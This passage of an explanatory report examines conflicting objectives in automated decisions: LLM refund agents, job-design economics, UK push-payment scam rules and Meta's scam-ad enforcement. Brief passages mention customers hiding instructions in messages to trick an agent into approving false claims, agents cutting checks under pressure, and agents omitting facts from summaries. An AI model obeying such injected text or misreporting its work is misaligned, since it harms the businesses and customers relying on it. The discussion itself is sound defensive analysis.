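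The researchers had a language model draft the return requests and checked the final 40 by hand. They combined each request with ten customer personalities to get 400 scenarios. In each scenario, a simulated customer negotiated with an agent that could look up orders and call other tools. The conversation could end in some form of refund, a replacement, a refusal, a referral to a human or the customer giving up. Four models played the agent: GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, and Qwen3.6-35B from Alibaba. All four reached the same outcome in only 4.2 per cent of scenarios, and all four differed in 13.3 per cent.

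Those figures are a poor guide to how often agents would disagree over ordinary returns, because the team selected requests that produced disagreement. They kept 35 of the 40 requests because one model, given the same request three times in trial runs, did not always produce the same answer. This was reasonable, since they were studying ambiguity. People found the requests hard too. Three annotators marked the plausible outcomes for ten of them and disagreed about at least one outcome for nine of the ten.

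Chance also accounts for a good deal. When the researchers ran 98 of the scenarios three times, GPT-4.1 reached the same outcome in 69.5 per cent of pairs of runs, and gpt-oss-120b in only 28.6 per cent. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed with each other in 21.1 per cent. This is awkward for the rough test of whether two agents still disagree when they have the same information. Two copies of gpt-oss-120b with identical instructions would usually disagree about these claims without having any conflict of objectives. A company that wants to use the test would have to run each agent many times and compare how often each one refuses. (The simulated customer also varied from run to run, so not all of the scatter comes from the agents.)

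The agents' instructions did shift those rates in a consistent direction. Borkakoty and colleagues wrote five personas, ranging from a "direct" agent that applies policy strictly to a "very helpful" one that puts customer satisfaction first and may bend small rules. With all four models, the direct persona refused most often and the very helpful persona least often. The link was modest, at 0.19, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Instead of refusing, some models paid more refunds, while others sent more cases to a human.

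This supports the idea that one model with two assignments will judge the same claim differently. It is weaker evidence about the shop's problem because the result partly follows from a prompt that allows an agent to bend rules, nobody scored the agents on money, and the study had no fraud agent. The models were also not the newest, and a later one, GPT-5.4, graded the conversations.

In 80 scenarios, the team also added text to the policy to settle each ambiguity, and the agents' adherence to policy rose by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. A blunt rule that dictated the resolution worked less well, because it sometimes forced outcomes that contradicted the agent's reasoning about the case. Clearer wording might therefore remove some of the disputes between a service agent and a fraud agent, though it wouldn't change their thresholds. Extraverted and neurotic customers did slightly better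 relative to the company's interest, and agreeable ones slightly worse. These correlations were tiny, none larger than 0.11, but a fraudster could learn to exploit the pattern.

### One agent or two

If the trouble comes from having two agents with lopsided scores, the shop could merge them and count both costs in full in the merged agent's score. That agent would estimate p once, compare it with 0.6, and pay or refuse. Some economic research on job design supports this. Itoh (1993), in *Job Design, Delegation, and Cooperation*, models an employer who can't observe effort, and finds that incentives can favour giving one worker a broad range of tasks over hiring a specialist for each. Corts (2007) cites two studies in which a firm has reason to design jobs so that workers bear the side effects their tasks have on other tasks. The refund is an extreme case because both costs come from a single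 decision.

Merging the agents won't fix a bad score, however. A merged agent scored on money kept still refuses every claim. Two separate agents will both use a threshold of 0.6 if each is charged $30 for refusing an honest claim and $20 for paying a fraudulent one. So the argument for keeping two agents has to be based on something other than their thresholds.

One possible reason to use two agents is separation of duties, the accounting practice under which no single person can both approve a payment and release it, so a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. With software, the worry is more often a customer who persuades the agent to approve a false claim or hides instructions in a message. If a fraudster can fool each agent 5 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, both agents fail in only one attempt in 400. But two agents that run on the same model and read the same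 message are likely to make the same mistakes, so their failures won't be independent. The second agent protects the shop if it works from different evidence, such as the courier's records, and never reads the customer's messages. It can do this with the same objective as the first agent, so separation of duties doesn't justify giving the two agents different thresholds.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) goes further and defends giving agents opposed goals. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) illustrates the argument with a court, where the trial is meant to find the truth but neither the prosecutor nor the defence lawyer has the job of finding it. A decision maker needs evidence on both sides of a question but can't check how hard anyone has looked for it, so rewards can depend only on the decision that follows. This is a problem with a single investigator, because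 evidence for and against cancels out, and finding both earns no more than finding nothing.

In this invented example, the shop normally pays a claim after two weeks. It pays at once if there is only evidence of honesty, refuses if there is only evidence of fraud, and keeps to the two weeks if there is both or neither. Looking for either kind of evidence costs the investigator $1 of effort and succeeds with probability 0.4.

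A single investigator gets a reward whenever the shop departs from its normal practice. Looking on one side earns the reward with probability 0.4. Looking on both sides earns it only if exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The second search adds just 0.08, so the reward must be at least $12.50 to justify another $1 of effort. The shop then pays the investigator $6 on average for $2 of work. If the shop instead hires two advocates, it can reward one when it pays the refund at once and the other when it refuses. Each earns the reward if their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which has probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A reward of about $4.17 is enough for each, and the shop pays the two of them a total of $2 on average. If each search succeeds half the time or more, no reward of this sort will persuade a single investigator to look on both sides.

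It is doubtful how much of this argument applies to software, because it depends on effort that nobody can observe, whereas a company can read an agent's log or program it to run both searches every time. The problem may not disappear completely, since the agents in Ma and colleagues' simulated company checked payment histories less often under pressure, and a log records that a search took place but not how well it was done. Still, a shop that suspects its agent of searching for evidence on only one side has cheaper remedies than adding a second agent to oppose it.

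The more serious objection is that the theory of advocates doesn't support letting the shop's two agents act on the account themselves, one by crediting it and the other by freezing it. In court, lawyers argue and a judge rules. In the economists' model too, the advocates only supply evidence, and a separate decision maker who shares the organisation's interests makes the choice. Applied to the refund, the theory would support two investigators, one looking for evidence in favour of the claim and the other for evidence against it, who report to a third party that uses the 0.6 threshold.

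Even then advocacy has drawbacks. Beniers and colleagues show that two advocates who search at the same time interfere with each other. Once one has found evidence, the other can at best return the decision to the normal practice, so the shop has to reward that result too and ends up paying advocates who found nothing. Having them search one after the other avoids much of this waste, but the decision then rests on less evidence or takes longer, which matters to a customer waiting for $120. The model also assumes that agents can neither hide nor forge what they find. A language-model agent can leave things out when it summarises a conversation, and the more its goal differs from the decision maker's, the less useful its summary is. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the theory, finds that biased agents cost less to hire than impartial ones even when their pay can depend on the information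 they provide. This saving is in wages, so it is hard to say how much of it would apply to agents that aren't paid.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a different argument for dividing work. If a worker has two duties and the employer can measure only one of them well, a strong reward for the measured duty draws effort away from the other. In the paper's main example, tying teachers' pay to test scores may lead them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. One solution is a flat wage. Another is to split the jobs, so that one person does the easily measured work for a strong reward and someone else does the rest for a weaker one. In the shop, blocked payments are easy to count but honest customers' trust is hard to measure, which looks like a reason to keep the fraud agent and the service agent separate.

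Another result in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. In its model, it is never best to make two workers jointly responsible for one task, and a disputed refund is one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom also say that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to sort tasks into jobs, since a worker's speed and the quality of the work can't always be separated. The two costs of a refund decision can't be separated either. A shop could create tasks it can measure separately by having one agent decide the refund and another trace parcels with the courier. Part of the paper's reasoning also depends on workers disliking risk and wanting higher pay for bearing it, which has no obvious counterpart in software.

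Economists disagree about when narrow jobs are best. In *Job Design and Incentives*, Balmaceda (2011) finds that firms narrow jobs to stop workers from gaming their targets by working hard on what pays well and neglecting what doesn't. He also finds that the case for narrow jobs weakens as the tasks become closer substitutes, which is the opposite of what Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded. It also weakens when moral standards motivate the workers. It is uncertain whether anything like moral standards restrains a language-model agent, and a shop would be unwise to rely on it.

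Because the two agents have different thresholds, their disagreements show the shop which claims are worth checking. They disagree only when p is between 0.2 and 0.9, and a $15 check that reveals the truth is worth making when p is anywhere from 0.125 to about 0.92. A merged agent that answers only "pay" or "refuse" doesn't show which claims were close. But if it also reported its estimate of p, the shop could pick out the doubtful claims directly, using a range suited to the cost of the check.

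## Bank payments between speed and protection from scams

A shop that pays a fraudulent refund loses its own money, but when a criminal tricks a bank's customer into making a transfer, the customer loses the money first, and the law decides how much the bank must repay. In the United Kingdom this kind of scam is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud. A criminal might pose as the customer's builder and email her new account details. She gives the instruction herself, so checks on her identity find nothing wrong. UK consumers lost £460 million to such scams in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study that the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned.

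Two automated functions inside the bank handle her transfer. One is meant to complete payments quickly. The other estimates the probability of a scam and can show a warning, hold the payment while staff ask questions, or stop it. Every hold delays a payment. But most of these scams use the Faster Payments System, which moves money between banks almost instantly, so a scam payment that the second function misses is hard to recover. Sending banks recovered only 16 per cent of the value of the claims that qualified for reimbursement.

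The evidence here comes from older kinds of live system. Banks told Frontier Economics about machine-learning models that score payments, fixed rules, scoring tools from outside suppliers and specialist staff who talk to customers. This evidence doesn't show whether any bank lets a language-model agent release or hold payments. Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, included agentic AI in its payments priorities of March 2026. That shows the regulator is interested in agentic AI, but it is little evidence that banks have deployed it.

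### Who pays for a scam

Until October 2024, reimbursement depended mostly on a voluntary code. Banks that had signed it returned 68 per cent of the money their customers lost to scams in 2023. Other firms, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee, returned 17 per cent.

On 7 October 2024 the PSR made it compulsory to reimburse victims of scams carried out through Faster Payments. The victim's bank must normally repay them within five business days, and the bank that received the money owes half. Criminals often collect the money through a "mule" account, which someone else has opened for them or lent to them, and the receiving bank is better placed than the victim's bank to notice such an account. The PSR (2023) presented the equal split as a way to give receiving banks an incentive to prevent scams for the first time. The Bank of England introduced similar rules for CHAPS, the system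 for large same-day payments.

Compulsory reimbursement is capped at £85,000 a claim. The PSR's *APP scams maximum level of reimbursement* (2024) explains that the regulator had earlier set the limit at £415,000 and consulted on the lower figure in September 2024 after firms raised concerns about the effect on their businesses. DLA Piper's *PSR confirms APP fraud reimbursement level to be reduced* (2024) attributes the change to pressure from smaller institutions. In the scheme's first year, the lower cap still covered more than 99 per cent of reimbursable claims and more than 95 per cent of their value.

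The customer's bank may also deduct an excess of up to £100, and it can refuse a claim if the customer didn't take enough care, for instance by ignoring a relevant warning. Neither rule applies to a customer whose vulnerability materially affected her ability to protect herself. The scheme excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, disputes about the quality of goods, and most transfers between a customer's own accounts. Customers can still complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service that a bank was at fault, as TLT's *Reforms to APP fraud regulation* notes, so a bank may sometimes owe more than the scheme's cap.

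### What liability does to the threshold

Suppose a customer asks her bank to send £1,000, the probability of a scam is p, and intervening costs the bank £5, perhaps for a phone call. Suppose too that an intervention always stops a scam. By the same comparison of expected costs that gave the shop its refund threshold, a bank that bears a share s of any loss saves money by intervening when

1,000sp > 5, or equivalently p > 0.005/s.

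A bank that bears none of the loss has no financial reason to intervene, however likely the scam. A bank that bears half the loss intervenes when the probability of a scam is above 1 per cent, and one that bears all of it intervenes above 0.5 per cent.

The £100 excess changes the figure slightly because, as Freshfields (2024) explains, a sending bank that chooses not to deduct it can't recover any of that amount from the receiving bank.

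| Arrangement | Sending bank's loss on a £1,000 scam | Intervenes above |
|---|---|---|
| Customer bears the loss | £0 | never |
| Banks split the loss, with a £100 excess | £450 | 1.11% |
| Banks split the loss equally | £500 | 1% |
| Sending bank waives the £100 excess | £550 | 0.91% |
| Sending bank bears the loss alone | £1,000 | 0.5% |

When two banks split the loss equally, neither may stop a payment even if stopping it would cost less than the expected loss. At p = 0.8 per cent, the expected loss is £8 and stopping the payment costs £5, but each bank's share of the loss is only £4, so neither intervenes. Like the shop's departments, each bank counts only part of the cost. The PSR accepted this weakness in order to involve the receiving bank, which may know things about the mule account that the sending bank can't see.

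The change also affected banks unevenly. If we treat the 2023 averages as expected shares of the loss on an outgoing scam, a bank that had signed the code bore 68 per cent, giving a threshold of about 0.7 per cent, and a bank outside it bore 17 per cent, giving a threshold of about 2.9 per cent. Under an equal split, both have a threshold of 1 per cent. By this rough arithmetic, the banks that already reimbursed most generously have slightly less reason than before to stop outgoing scams, though they have gained a reason to stop incoming ones. These banks told Frontier Economics, however, that the policy reinforced what they were already doing and helped to justify spending on incoming payments.

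A bank outside the code described a much bigger change. The new liability prompted its chief executive to lead a review of fraud controls, and the bank added machine-learning models, a way to hold and release risky payments, and closer monitoring of incoming money. It reported losses about 50 per cent below its forecast. The rule about who pays had changed the bank's objective, and people then had to rebuild its systems to match. An automated system that keeps its old threshold after such a change continues to apply a policy the organisation has abandoned.

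The calculation still omits the cost to honest customers whose payments are delayed. Suppose a hold costs each of them £10 in inconvenience. With everyone's costs included, an intervention is worthwhile only if 1,000p is more than 5 + 10(1 − p), that is, when p is above about 1.5 per cent. Counting the victim's distress would lower that threshold. A bank that bears the whole loss and counts only its own costs would intervene from 0.5 per cent. It would hold many payments that it should let through, because liability makes it count the victim's loss but not the honest customer's inconvenience.

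An intervention doesn't always work, either. If only half the victims believe the bank's warning, every threshold in the table doubles. Staff at some banks call persuading a victim "breaking the spell", and firms told the FCA that a customer who trusts the fraudster may send the money through another bank if the first one refuses the payment.

### A power to delay and a duty that cuts both ways

Since 30 October 2024, HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* have let banks hold a payment beyond the normal fixed time limit if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has acted fraudulently or dishonestly. The power covers sterling payments within the UK that the payer, rather than the recipient, initiates.

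If a customer orders a payment on a Monday in an ordinary week, the bank must establish its grounds for any delay by the end of Tuesday. By then it must also tell her about the delay, the reasons for it and anything it needs from her, unless telling her would be unlawful. It can hold the money until the end of Friday at the latest, and only to contact her or others who can help it decide. It owes her any interest and charges that result from the delay, even if it never makes the payment. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) interprets that liability narrowly. It includes a late fee on a credit card but not a missed investment opportunity, so the bank doesn't have to cover most of the honest customer's £10 loss.

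The FCA's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024) points out that banks don't have to use their power to hold payments. It adds that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious, since many customers have good reasons for erratic spending. A bank needs an objective factual basis for its suspicion, but not certainty. It must also pay as soon as it is satisfied that it should, so it can't have a policy of holding every doubtful payment for the full period.

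The Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules requiring firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, applies to both functions. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, whether by action or inaction, and must support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. The FCA's *Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022) distinguishes "positive friction", such as slowing down a risky transaction to give a customer time to think, from "sludge", obstacles that unreasonably keep customers from acting in their own interests. Under the payment guidance, banks should likewise calibrate their fraud technology to catch fraud while minimising the effect on legitimate payments.

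This makes the bank responsible for the trade-off but doesn't set a threshold, so two banks could both comply in good faith with quite different ones. A bank can't reasonably assign speed to one system and preventing harm to another, then treat the Duty as met because each system hits its own target.

### Losses after the change

Frontier Economics estimates that the monthly value of authorised push payment scams sent over Faster Payments was about 21 per cent lower in the year after October 2024 than in April to December 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million sent dropped from £181 to £116. The share of all confirmed losses that banks reimbursed rose from 54 to 65 per cent.

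The official figures on reimbursement look better because they cover a narrower set of scams. In the 18 months to 31 March 2026, 88 per cent of the money lost in claims that qualified, or £316 million, was returned, according to the PSR's dashboard (2026). Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified. Banks closed 82 per cent within five business days and rejected 3 per cent because the customer hadn't taken enough care.

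The industry's own figures seem to show the opposite. Neopay's *UK Finance Fraud Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the banking trade body's annual report, reports that APP losses rose 19 per cent in 2025 to £576.4 million. Much of the conflict arises because UK Finance counts a scam when a bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the money leaves the account, and victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. The two sources broadly agree once investment scams are removed and the dates are aligned, but this leaves the scheme's effect on investment scams not yet known.

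It is also hard to say how much of the fall the scheme caused, because it applied to every bank at once and left no comparison group. The best evidence is that the five firms with the highest initial rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by between 52 and 94 per cent, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23 per cent. This is what one would expect from the liability calculation, since the worst-affected firms had the most to lose. But some of the pattern would appear without any policy, because firms with weak controls had easy improvements to make and unusually high fraud rates tend to fall back towards normal.

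Some fraud moved to payments for which banks don't have to bear any of the loss. Consumers' losses from international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, although they were already rising before the scheme. One bank told Frontier Economics that it had limited the value of cryptocurrency and international transfers after long resisting such blunt measures. This went further than its liability under the scheme would justify, and banks also cite customers' trust as a reason to prevent fraud.

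Prevention and administration cost the industry an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, against the £73 million reduction in scams. If Frontier Economics adds a likely fall in scams that victims haven't yet reported, and attributes the whole international increase to the scheme, the net benefit is between minus £4 million and £8 million. It thinks the true figure is probably positive because fraud would have grown without the scheme. These figures exclude the cost of delays to honest customers, which it couldn't put a monetary value on.

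### Payments held and accounts frozen

Banks stop more payments than they used to. In Frontier Economics' technical report, one firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". But banks supplied no comparable data on how many payments they hold, how many of those are false positives or how long honest customers wait. Under FCA guidance, banks should record the grounds, length, value and outcome of every delay, so they ought to have some of this information. In 2024 the FCA planned to collect it through ordinary supervision at first and to consult later on permanent reporting.

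Without those numbers, nobody outside a bank can tell whether its threshold is too low. The regulator can count scam losses to the nearest million pounds but has only anecdotes about holds on genuine payments. Banks say they aim their checks at risky payments and vulnerable customers, and one reported that its new controls hold fewer genuine payments than they did at first.

The Financial Ombudsman Service told Frontier Economics that it received relatively few complaints about delays. Browne Jacobson's *FCA payments regulatory priorities* reports that complaints to the ombudsman about payments firms fell by 9 per cent between 2024 and 2025, but that total covers every subject, not just blocked payments. The low number of complaints about delays is mildly reassuring, but a hold of up to four days often ends before a formal complaint would be worth the trouble, and some customers are glad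 that the bank stepped in.

A frozen account can do more damage than a delayed payment. The four-day limit covers only outgoing payments. If a bank suspects that incoming money is criminal, money-laundering law may forbid the bank to release it, and the FCA asks for a decision as quickly as practicable. A consumer organisation described a client with very limited mobility who relied on online banking and suffered from freezes and delays. Others worry that banks will close the accounts of honest people because they can't easily tell them from money mules. Frontier Economics judges that risk to be limited, partly because several large banks expected no material effect on access. Those banks already had extensive controls, so their answers are weaker evidence about firms that have only just built theirs.

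### Disagreement over the bill

Consumer groups value the scheme but object that firms apply it unevenly. Firms reimbursed between 21 and 94 per cent of confirmed losses, though differences in record-keeping explain some of the range. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims on the grounds that the customer had been careless, while others never used that exception.

Banks complain that the exception is hard to apply even when a customer has been careless, and a few suspect that more people are inventing scams to claim refunds. There is little recorded evidence of either kind of abuse. Firms rejected only 0.5 per cent of claims by value because the customer had invented the scam, and only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025, so most had little reason to become less careful. Smaller firms have a better case about cost, since one firm's annual reimbursements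 rose by the equivalent of 2.6 per cent of revenue. Firms that serve businesses add that holding a payment can delay wages or a property purchase.

The PSR regards the results as a sign that the incentives work and hasn't proposed abandoning them. Its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. The agenda includes claims that banks can't resolve within 35 business days, possible guidance on how careful customers must be, and annual data on the platforms and services that fraudsters use to reach their victims. Some of the firms and groups that Frontier Economics interviewed argue that the scheme puts the cost mainly on banks, when much of the fraud begins with online platforms and telecoms companies that may be better placed to prevent it.

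## Advertising revenue and scam detection at Meta

Many scams that end in a bank transfer begin with an advertisement. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (November 2025) reports a British regulator's finding that Meta's products, including Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, played a part in 54 per cent of payment-scam losses in 2023. Reuters based its investigation on internal documents that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions had written since 2021. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams".

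Meta's systems are live, but they are automated auctions and classifiers (programs that estimate which category something belongs to), not language-model agents. The conflict still has the same structure as the one in the shop. One system sells advertising space, which brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue. Another looks for fraudulent advertisers, and blocking one removes a paying bidder from the auction. Unlike a shop, which loses money when it misses a fraud, Meta earns money from a fraudulent ad, and the user bears the loss.

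### How an ad reaches a user

An advertiser first chooses an audience by categories such as age or actions such as liking a page. Ads aimed at the same person then compete in an automated auction. According to Instagram's help page, machine-learning models give each ad a "total value score" based on three major factors, including the advertiser's bid and the estimated action rate, which is the chance that this person will respond as the advertiser wants. Ad quality also counts, according to Social Media Today's summary of Facebook's explanation.

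The highest bid therefore doesn't always win. Santa Clara County Counsel's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against Meta, gives a simplified example. A $2 bid with a quality value of $2 beats a $3 bid with a quality value of $0.50.

Ranking ads by predicted response can help fraudsters. Reuters reports that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them because Meta's personalisation system is designed to match ads to users' interests. This can happen even if the system does not favour fraud, since a click on a scam looks much like a click on an honest offer.

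Meta also gives advertisers a generative AI tool that rewrites their ads. The Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tried it in November 2025 with an ad promising a weekly return of 10 per cent, as he describes in an article reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The tool generated ten variants, some making claims that Reuters' rules against false statements forbade him to use. He ran his own version, which another of Meta's programs should have stopped, and it appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 users.

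### What happens to a suspected scammer

Before the bidding, automated systems estimate the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans the advertiser only if that estimate is at least 95 per cent, according to the documents. Below that level, a likely scammer can stay in the auction but has to pay more to win. Reuters doesn't report the probability at which the higher prices begin.

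Under the rule that set the shop's refund threshold, a 95 per cent threshold makes sense for a company that considers wrongly banning an honest advertiser 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudulent one alone. If the scores are accurate, 94 out of 100 advertisers scored at 94 per cent are fraudulent, but all 100 can keep advertising. Meta may have been especially worried about false positives. Santa Clara County Counsel quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company put avoiding mistaken takedowns ahead of safety.

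Immediate advertising income gives Meta no reason to ban fraudulent advertisers, because they pay too, but the company has other reasons to do so. Stone told Reuters that Meta fights scams aggressively because users, legitimate advertisers and the company itself don't want them.

Under other rules, Meta treated some advertisers more leniently. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active. When automated systems flagged ads from Meta's large Chinese agency partners, the ads kept running until a person reviewed them, which could take days. According to one internal document, this delay gave scammers enough time to achieve what they wanted.

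### How much money was involved

In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1 per cent of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and other prohibited goods and services, including illegal gambling and banned medical products. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta later found that the true figure was lower, because the estimate had included many legitimate ads, but he declined to give the new figure. He added that Meta had made the estimate to validate its planned spending on measures against fraud and other abuse, which it then carried out.

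Meta earned about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, according to a separate document. That was just over 4 per cent of its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion such ads a day, so it earned about $1.28 for every thousand shown.

Later accounts have reported these figures less accurately. Engadget's *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads* suggests that scams could account for as much as 10 per cent of revenue, but that estimate also includes gambling and banned goods. *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*, a release from the US Virgin Islands justice department, assigns the projection to 2025 instead of 2024.

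Meta also cites its results. Stone told Reuters in November 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far that year. A month later, according to Fortune (2025), he said that Meta's teams had doubled their goal for reducing scams and that reports had fallen by "well over 50%" in 15 months. By October 2026 he was saying that Meta had removed more than 159 million scam ads.

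The number of removals doesn't show how many scams remained, and Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions how much a fall in user reports shows. People may stop reporting if nothing happens when they do. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports about fraudsters' messages, though the estimate didn't cover ads. A 58 per cent fall in reports is still large enough to suggest some real improvement. An updated estimate of how many scam ads are shown each day would be better evidence, and Meta has made such an estimate at least once.

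### The limit on lost revenue

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers wasn't allowed to take actions that could cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its total revenue, according to a document from that February. Reuters calculated the limit as $135 million, based on Meta's revenue of about $90 billion for the period. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Stone said that the 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

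If staff treated the allowance as a limit, scam detection took priority until the allowance was used up, and after that revenue took priority, however strong the evidence against an advertiser. The rule also measured enforcement only by its cost to Meta. Suppose two scammers each spend $10 million on ads, one to sell shoddy shoes and the other to empty people's pension accounts. Banning either one uses up the same amount of the allowance. Banning a scammer who spends $100,000 uses up much less of it, so the rule protects the biggest spenders.

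The manager noted that honest ads blocked by mistake also counted towards the limit. If a fifth of the blocked revenue came from honest advertisers, a $135 million limit would cover $108 million of genuine scams. If half did, it would cover $67.5 million. A team under such a limit has good reason to act only when it is almost certain that an advertiser is a scammer, even if that leaves many probable scammers alone.

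The limit was tighter if Meta counted all the revenue from blocked ads than if it subtracted what replacement ads paid. Scam ads with a higher legal risk earned Meta $3.5 billion every six months, and $135 million is less than 4 per cent of that. But when Meta blocks an ad, another advertiser usually takes the space. If the replacement pays 90 per cent as much, Meta could block ads worth $1.35 billion before it lost $135 million. Reuters doesn't specify which way Meta counted.

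Meta's targets suggest that the limit was looser than it appears. Executives planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025, then to 6 per cent in 2026 and 5.8 per cent in 2027. On revenue of $90 billion, a cut of 2.8 percentage points is about $2.5 billion, nearly 19 times the reported limit. The targets and the limit are compatible only if other advertisers replaced most of the lost revenue, other teams made much of the cut, or Stone is right that the limit wasn't strict.

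Santa Clara County Counsel point out that these targets are flawed because they are shares of revenue, so Meta could meet them by earning more from honest ads. Meta's revenue grew to about $201 billion in 2025. Cutting prohibited ads' share of revenue from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent in 2025 would be a 28 per cent reduction, but the revenue from those ads would fall by only 12 per cent, from $16.6 billion to $14.7 billion.

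Reuters' later reporting on China shows more clearly how revenue overrode enforcement. In May 2025, Meta's staff found 800 advertising accounts that had brought in $28 million from prohibited ads in a month. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the Chinese agencies that controlled many of them, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million of the total, and first wanted to check that colleagues working on advertising growth wouldn't object. Stone said that these numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

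In the second half of 2024, a dedicated team at Meta cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue that came from prohibited ads from 19 to 9 per cent. Meta then disbanded the team after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive), according to a document. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 per cent. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg didn't order its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide, including in China. Stone added that automated systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from Meta's Chinese partners in 18 months.

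### Higher prices for suspected scammers

In 2024, Meta introduced "penalty bids", which charge suspected scammers higher prices. An invented example shows how they can reduce fraud and still earn money. Two honest advertisers bid $10 and $9 for a thousand views, competing with a scammer who will pay up to $11 in half of the auctions and up to $15 in the other half. The winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, so without a penalty the scammer always wins and pays $10.

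Now suppose the auction counts a suspect's bid at only 80 per cent of its value. The $11 bid counts as $8.80 and loses, so an honest advertiser gets the space for $9. The $15 bid counts as $12 and still wins, but the scammer pays $12.50, because 80 per cent of $12.50 is $10.

| Policy, over 100 auctions | Auctions a scammer wins | Meta's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100 | $1,000 |
| Penalty | 50 | $1,075 |
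| Ban | 0 | $900 |

The penalty halves the number of scam ads and raises revenue. Revenue would fall only if the penalty drove out more than about 71 per cent of the scam ads.

Stone, speaking for Meta, said the aim of penalty bids was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and a slight drop in overall advertising revenue. This is consistent with the documents as Reuters describes them, in which higher prices offset only some of the revenue lost on scam ads that no longer ran. So there is little evidence that penalty bids made Meta more money than doing nothing would have.

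Charging suspected scammers higher prices probably let more scam ads run than a ban would have. Santa Clara County Counsel argues that Meta had already identified these advertisers as likely scammers and needed only to reject them. That is convincing for an advertiser rated 94 per cent likely to be a scammer, but much less so for one rated 50 per cent. Meta could instead require doubtful advertisers to prove their identity, which would give it information that a higher price doesn't.

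Higher prices also first drive out the scammers who make the least from each view. Those who take the most from their victims can afford to stay, so the harm may fall by less than the number of scam ads. Honest advertisers who look suspicious and have thin profit margins would also be among the first to leave.

The penalty also raises the cost to Meta of banning the $15 scammer from $1 to $3.50 per auction. Without the penalty, the ban costs $1 because an honest advertiser pays $9 for space that had sold for $10. If the detection team had a limit on lost revenue, it could ban fewer of the scammers who pay the penalty. Santa Clara County Counsel allege that Meta can adjust the 95 per cent threshold to hit revenue targets. They attribute this to internal Meta documents, but only "on information and belief" and without naming or quoting any.

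In 2024 Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 biggest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices. Meta raised the company's prices but kept it as a customer, an example of what the policy could mean in practice. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the firm.

### Regulators and courts

According to a document from November 2024, Meta's income from legally risky scam ads was almost certainly larger than the likely cost of settling with regulators. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone disputed this, saying it wasn't company policy.

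Taiwan required platforms to verify every advertiser's identity, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits there, and Meta complied. Taiwan's digital ministry reports that investment scam ads fell by 96 per cent, though it had also taken other measures. According to Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29 per cent in the markets that required it. But the auction then showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries, so Meta recovered much of the revenue and those people were exposed to the scams instead.

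Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8 per cent. It decided not to do this unless lawmakers required it. Stone said verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools. Stone also said that advertisers Meta considers verified now account for 70 per cent of its revenue.

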